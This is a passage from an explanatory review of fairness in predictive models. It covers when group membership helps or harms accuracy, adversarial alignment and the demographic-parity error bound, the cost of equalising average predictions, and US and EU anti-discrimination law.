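Without any group information, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven data sets. It raised that accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients. The corrected model is still group-blind, so these gains come from correcting errors that a better group-blind model could avoid. MARLA may also give extra weight to people whose outcomes are merely unpredictable or whose labels are wrong, since the network also assigns their recorded labels a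 low probability.

### When group membership makes predictions worse

Suriyakumar and colleagues show that using group membership can reduce a group's accuracy in practice, although it could not with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. They trained logistic regressions, with and without age and sex as inputs, to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients. The table gives the models' error rates on the training data.

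| Patients | Number | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women aged 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men aged 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The overall error rate fell, but the error rates for young men and older women rose. The model had one coefficient for sex and others for age, so it could not represent an effect of age that differs between men and women. But the increases were small, about one more error among young men and three more among older women.

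On held-out patients, adding age and sex in this way raised the overall error rate by 1.0 point. Training a separate model for each of the six groups lowered the overall rate by 7.0 points but raised one group's by 7.8 points. On another data set, which grouped 7,797 patients by age and HIV status, separate models lowered the overall error rate by 0.4 points but raised one group's by 23.3 points.

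In four of six clinical data sets, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding group membership to a logistic regression in the standard way significantly raised the error rate of at least one group. They used a lenient 10% significance level, and because they rebalanced the labels within groups, the error rates do not describe the original patients. They attribute the harm to models that are too simple and to choosing between models by average performance, which can favour a model that helps one group and harms another.

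A simple safeguard is to keep the group-blind model for any group whose outcomes it predicts more accurately. Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding sex and race to the model lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. Returning these men to the group-blind model removes that increase, but a separate model for them would have been 15.6 points more accurate than the group-blind one. The developer should choose each group's model using different records from those used for the final test, or chance differences between the models will look like gains.

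Ustun and colleagues turn the safeguard into two requirements for split models. The first, rationality, is that each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as the pooled model. The second, envy-freeness, is that it must be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model. If either condition fails, most members of some group have a reason to withhold or misreport their membership. In the kidney study, the error rate for men whose race was recorded as "other" would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race.

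To meet both conditions, Ustun and colleagues start with a pooled model and split it by one attribute at a time, such as sex and then age. They discard any set of models that significantly violates a condition on held-out data. On five data sets covering income, rearrest, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the best version of this method had no significant violations in the final test, while separate logistic regressions for every combination of attributes had five in total. For sleep apnoea, the method needed only two models for six groups and reduced one group's error rate by 30.8 percentage points. But finding no significant violation is weak reassurance for small groups, because the test is unlikely to detect harm to them.

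### Groups learned from the features

Demographic groups may not be the best way to divide people between models. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) trains a small neural network that assigns each person to a group using only their features, and a separate logistic regression for each learned group. The training objective rewards groups whose members do better with their own model than with the pooled model or another group's. The table compares this method's accuracy, with two learned groups, to that of a pooled logistic regression and of separate regressions for two demographic groups.

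| Data set | Demographic split | Learned groups | Demographic groups | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Race | 83.4% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Rearrest | Race | 65.7% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| Violent rearrest | Race | 81.9% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| German credit | Sex | 74.2% | 65.9% | 70.7% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 90.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |

On every data set, splitting by the demographic attribute gave lower accuracy than pooling, although some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Race, sex and age therefore seem to be poor guides to where a logistic regression needs different weights.

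The learned groups depend only on the features, so two people with the same features always get the same prediction. The system is therefore still a group-blind model, though a more flexible one than a single logistic regression. That flexibility can help when a single regression is too simple, but it cannot recover the accuracy lost by ignoring group membership when the labelling functions differ across demographic groups. On the Adult data, fitting a separate regression to each cluster found by an ordinary clustering algorithm gave 82.9%, nearly as good as the learned groups. This suggests that much of the gain comes from flexibility, and a single neural network trained on everyone would be a more demanding comparison.

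Similarly, the paper's guarantee that learned groups can match demographic ones holds only if some function recovers the demographic group from the features. In that case, an unrestricted group-blind model already has no disadvantage.

### Making the groups look alike to the model

Some developers instead try to remove group information from the model's internal representation, the numbers a network computes from the features before it makes a prediction. They train a second network, the adversary, to guess a person's group from the representation, and train the main network to make the adversary fail. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, any decision rule built on it gives a "yes" to the same share of each group, a property called demographic parity.

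When base rates differ, demographic parity forces errors. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a yes/no rule satisfies it, then

Err_0 + Err_1 ≥ |b_0 − b_1|,

where b_s is the base rate in group s. The proof is short:

1. Let r_s be the share of group s that gets a "yes". If a group has more positive labels than "yes" decisions, or the reverse, the difference must consist of errors, so Err_s ≥ |b_s − r_s|.
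2. Demographic parity means that r_0 = r_1 = r. Adding the two groups' errors gives Err_0 + Err_1 ≥ |b_0 − r| + |r − b_1|.
3. The distance from b_0 to r plus the distance from r to b_1 is at least the distance from b_0 to b_1.

At least one group therefore has an error rate no lower than half the difference in base rates. The proof does not depend on the features, so better features or a group-aware model cannot avoid the bound. If the shares of "yes" decisions differ by an amount g, the sum of the errors is at least |b_0 − b_1| − g, so approximate parity relaxes the bound but does not remove it.

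The bound can be exact. If everyone in one group has a positive label and everyone in the other has a negative one, answering "yes" to everyone gives error rates of 0% and 100%, which add up to the 100-point difference in base rates. But when outcomes are noisy, the combined error can be much higher than the bound. In the original low/high population, where covariate shift holds, the base rates are 20% and 50%, so the errors must add up to at least 30%. The best unconstrained rule already has errors of 16% and 34%. A group-blind rule can give "yes" to equal shares of both groups only if it ignores the low/high feature. The most accurate such rule answers "no" to everyone, which raises the errors to 20% and 50%, even though the groups share a labelling function.

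Zhao and Gordon tested alignment on the Adult data, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They varied how strongly the main network tried to defeat the adversary:

| Strength of alignment | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Accuracy gap | Difference in share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
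| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The strongest alignment raised the overall error rate from 15.7% to 20.1% and left the accuracy gap almost unchanged, at 11.2 percentage points instead of 11.5. The error rate for each group, calculated from the sum and gap of the two groups' rates, rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. The accuracy gap rises again at the highest alignment strength, although Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing, and the differences are small enough to be random variation.

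The alignment results are less bad for a developer who wants demographic parity for its own sake. At a strength of 5, alignment removed most of the difference in "yes" decisions and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. Raising the strength from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points to the error and barely changed the difference.

Jones and colleagues proved that alignment can improve accuracy only when it counters a bias confined to the training data. They tested this in 660 training runs on medical images, comparing two alignment methods with ordinary training. When training and test images came from the same population, alignment with a standard adversary reduced accuracy or left it about the same in all eleven combinations of data set and group.

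Jones and colleagues then biased one group's training data by dropping some cases, degrading the images or changing the labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Alignment improved that group's accuracy only with degraded images, and only when the images strongly revealed group membership. When the images revealed little about group membership, alignment substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the network could not discard the group information without also discarding signs of disease. They also point out that a developer needs unbiased data to confirm that alignment works, but a developer who had such data could simply train on it.

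### The price of equal average predictions

Developers sometimes ask for less than matching representations and require only that the two groups have the same average prediction. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give the exact minimum cost for a group-blind model. If π_0 and π_1 are the groups' population shares, the squared loss rises by at least

π_0 · π_1 · gap² / R².

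Here "gap" is the difference between the groups' average predictions under the best group-blind model, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. To derive the formula, let q_1(x) again be group 1's share of the people at x:

1. Changing the best model's prediction at x by d(x) adds the average of d(x)² to the squared loss.
2. The gap equals the covariance between the predictions and q_1(x), divided by π_0 · π_1. Removing the gap means bringing this covariance to zero.
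3. The smallest change that does so is a multiple of q_1(x) − π_1. Its average square is the original covariance squared, divided by the variance of q_1(x), which equals the formula above.

In the original low/high population with groups of equal size, the gap is 0.30 and R² is 0.36, so removing the gap adds 0.25 × 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.0625 to the squared loss, raising it by 38%, from 0.165 to 0.2275. Equalising the average predictions here requires predicting 0.35 for everyone, which is 0.15 too high on average for group 0 and 0.15 too low for group 1. Halving the gap would add a quarter as much loss, because the added loss grows with the square of the reduction.

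Hounzinhin and colleagues write about software tutors, which use such predictions to decide which students need help. If one group knows less on average, equalising the predictions makes its members appear more likely to succeed than they are, and the tutor may offer them less help or end their practice too early.

In experiments with a network that predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, removing the gap between groups raised the squared error of the probabilities by 0.021 on average. If the original predictions were nearly optimal, this means that predictions typically changed by about 14 percentage points. Erasing group information from the network's internal state left most of the gap, because the output also depended on the skill that the next question tested.

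Before using such a correction, a developer can estimate the resulting loss in performance by fitting the correction on one set of students, measuring its effect on another and testing it on a third. On the Eedi data set, the measured loss fell within the predicted range in all five overlapping divisions of the data, and the reduction in the gap carried over to new classes in four. In a simulated tutor, tested without real students, the objective and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the model contained group information. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked as well as more elaborate policies that protected each group's knowledge.

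### Where the law restricts group membership

The law may rule out the most accurate remedy. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars these characteristics from credit scoring, so a lender cannot use separate models for men and women, even if they would be more accurate. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

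The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed other parts of the regulation. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule effectively ends liability under the act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice has unequal effects. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define special credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

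NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that this practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil-rights and community groups challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October. While the rule stands, lenders have less legal reason to look for a group-blind model that serves a disadvantaged group better.

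Employment law is equally strict about inputs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot use a separate regression line for each racial group, even if separate lines would predict job performance more accurately.

Using group membership only in training is legally different because the finished model treats two applicants with the same features alike. It may still be unlawful, since a court could ask whether the developer chose the model because of race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored high enough. The Court also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it.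 Training a model with attention to each group's errors is more like designing a test than discarding its results, but courts may not accept the comparison. Lenders may also lack the data to do this, because Regulation B generally stops them from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring for home loans.

European Union law separates the two uses more explicitly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act provides an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This exception does not cover using the data as an input for decisions about individuals. Sex is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, but equal-treatment law can rule it out as an input. In 2011, the EU's Court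 of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of accurate statistics.
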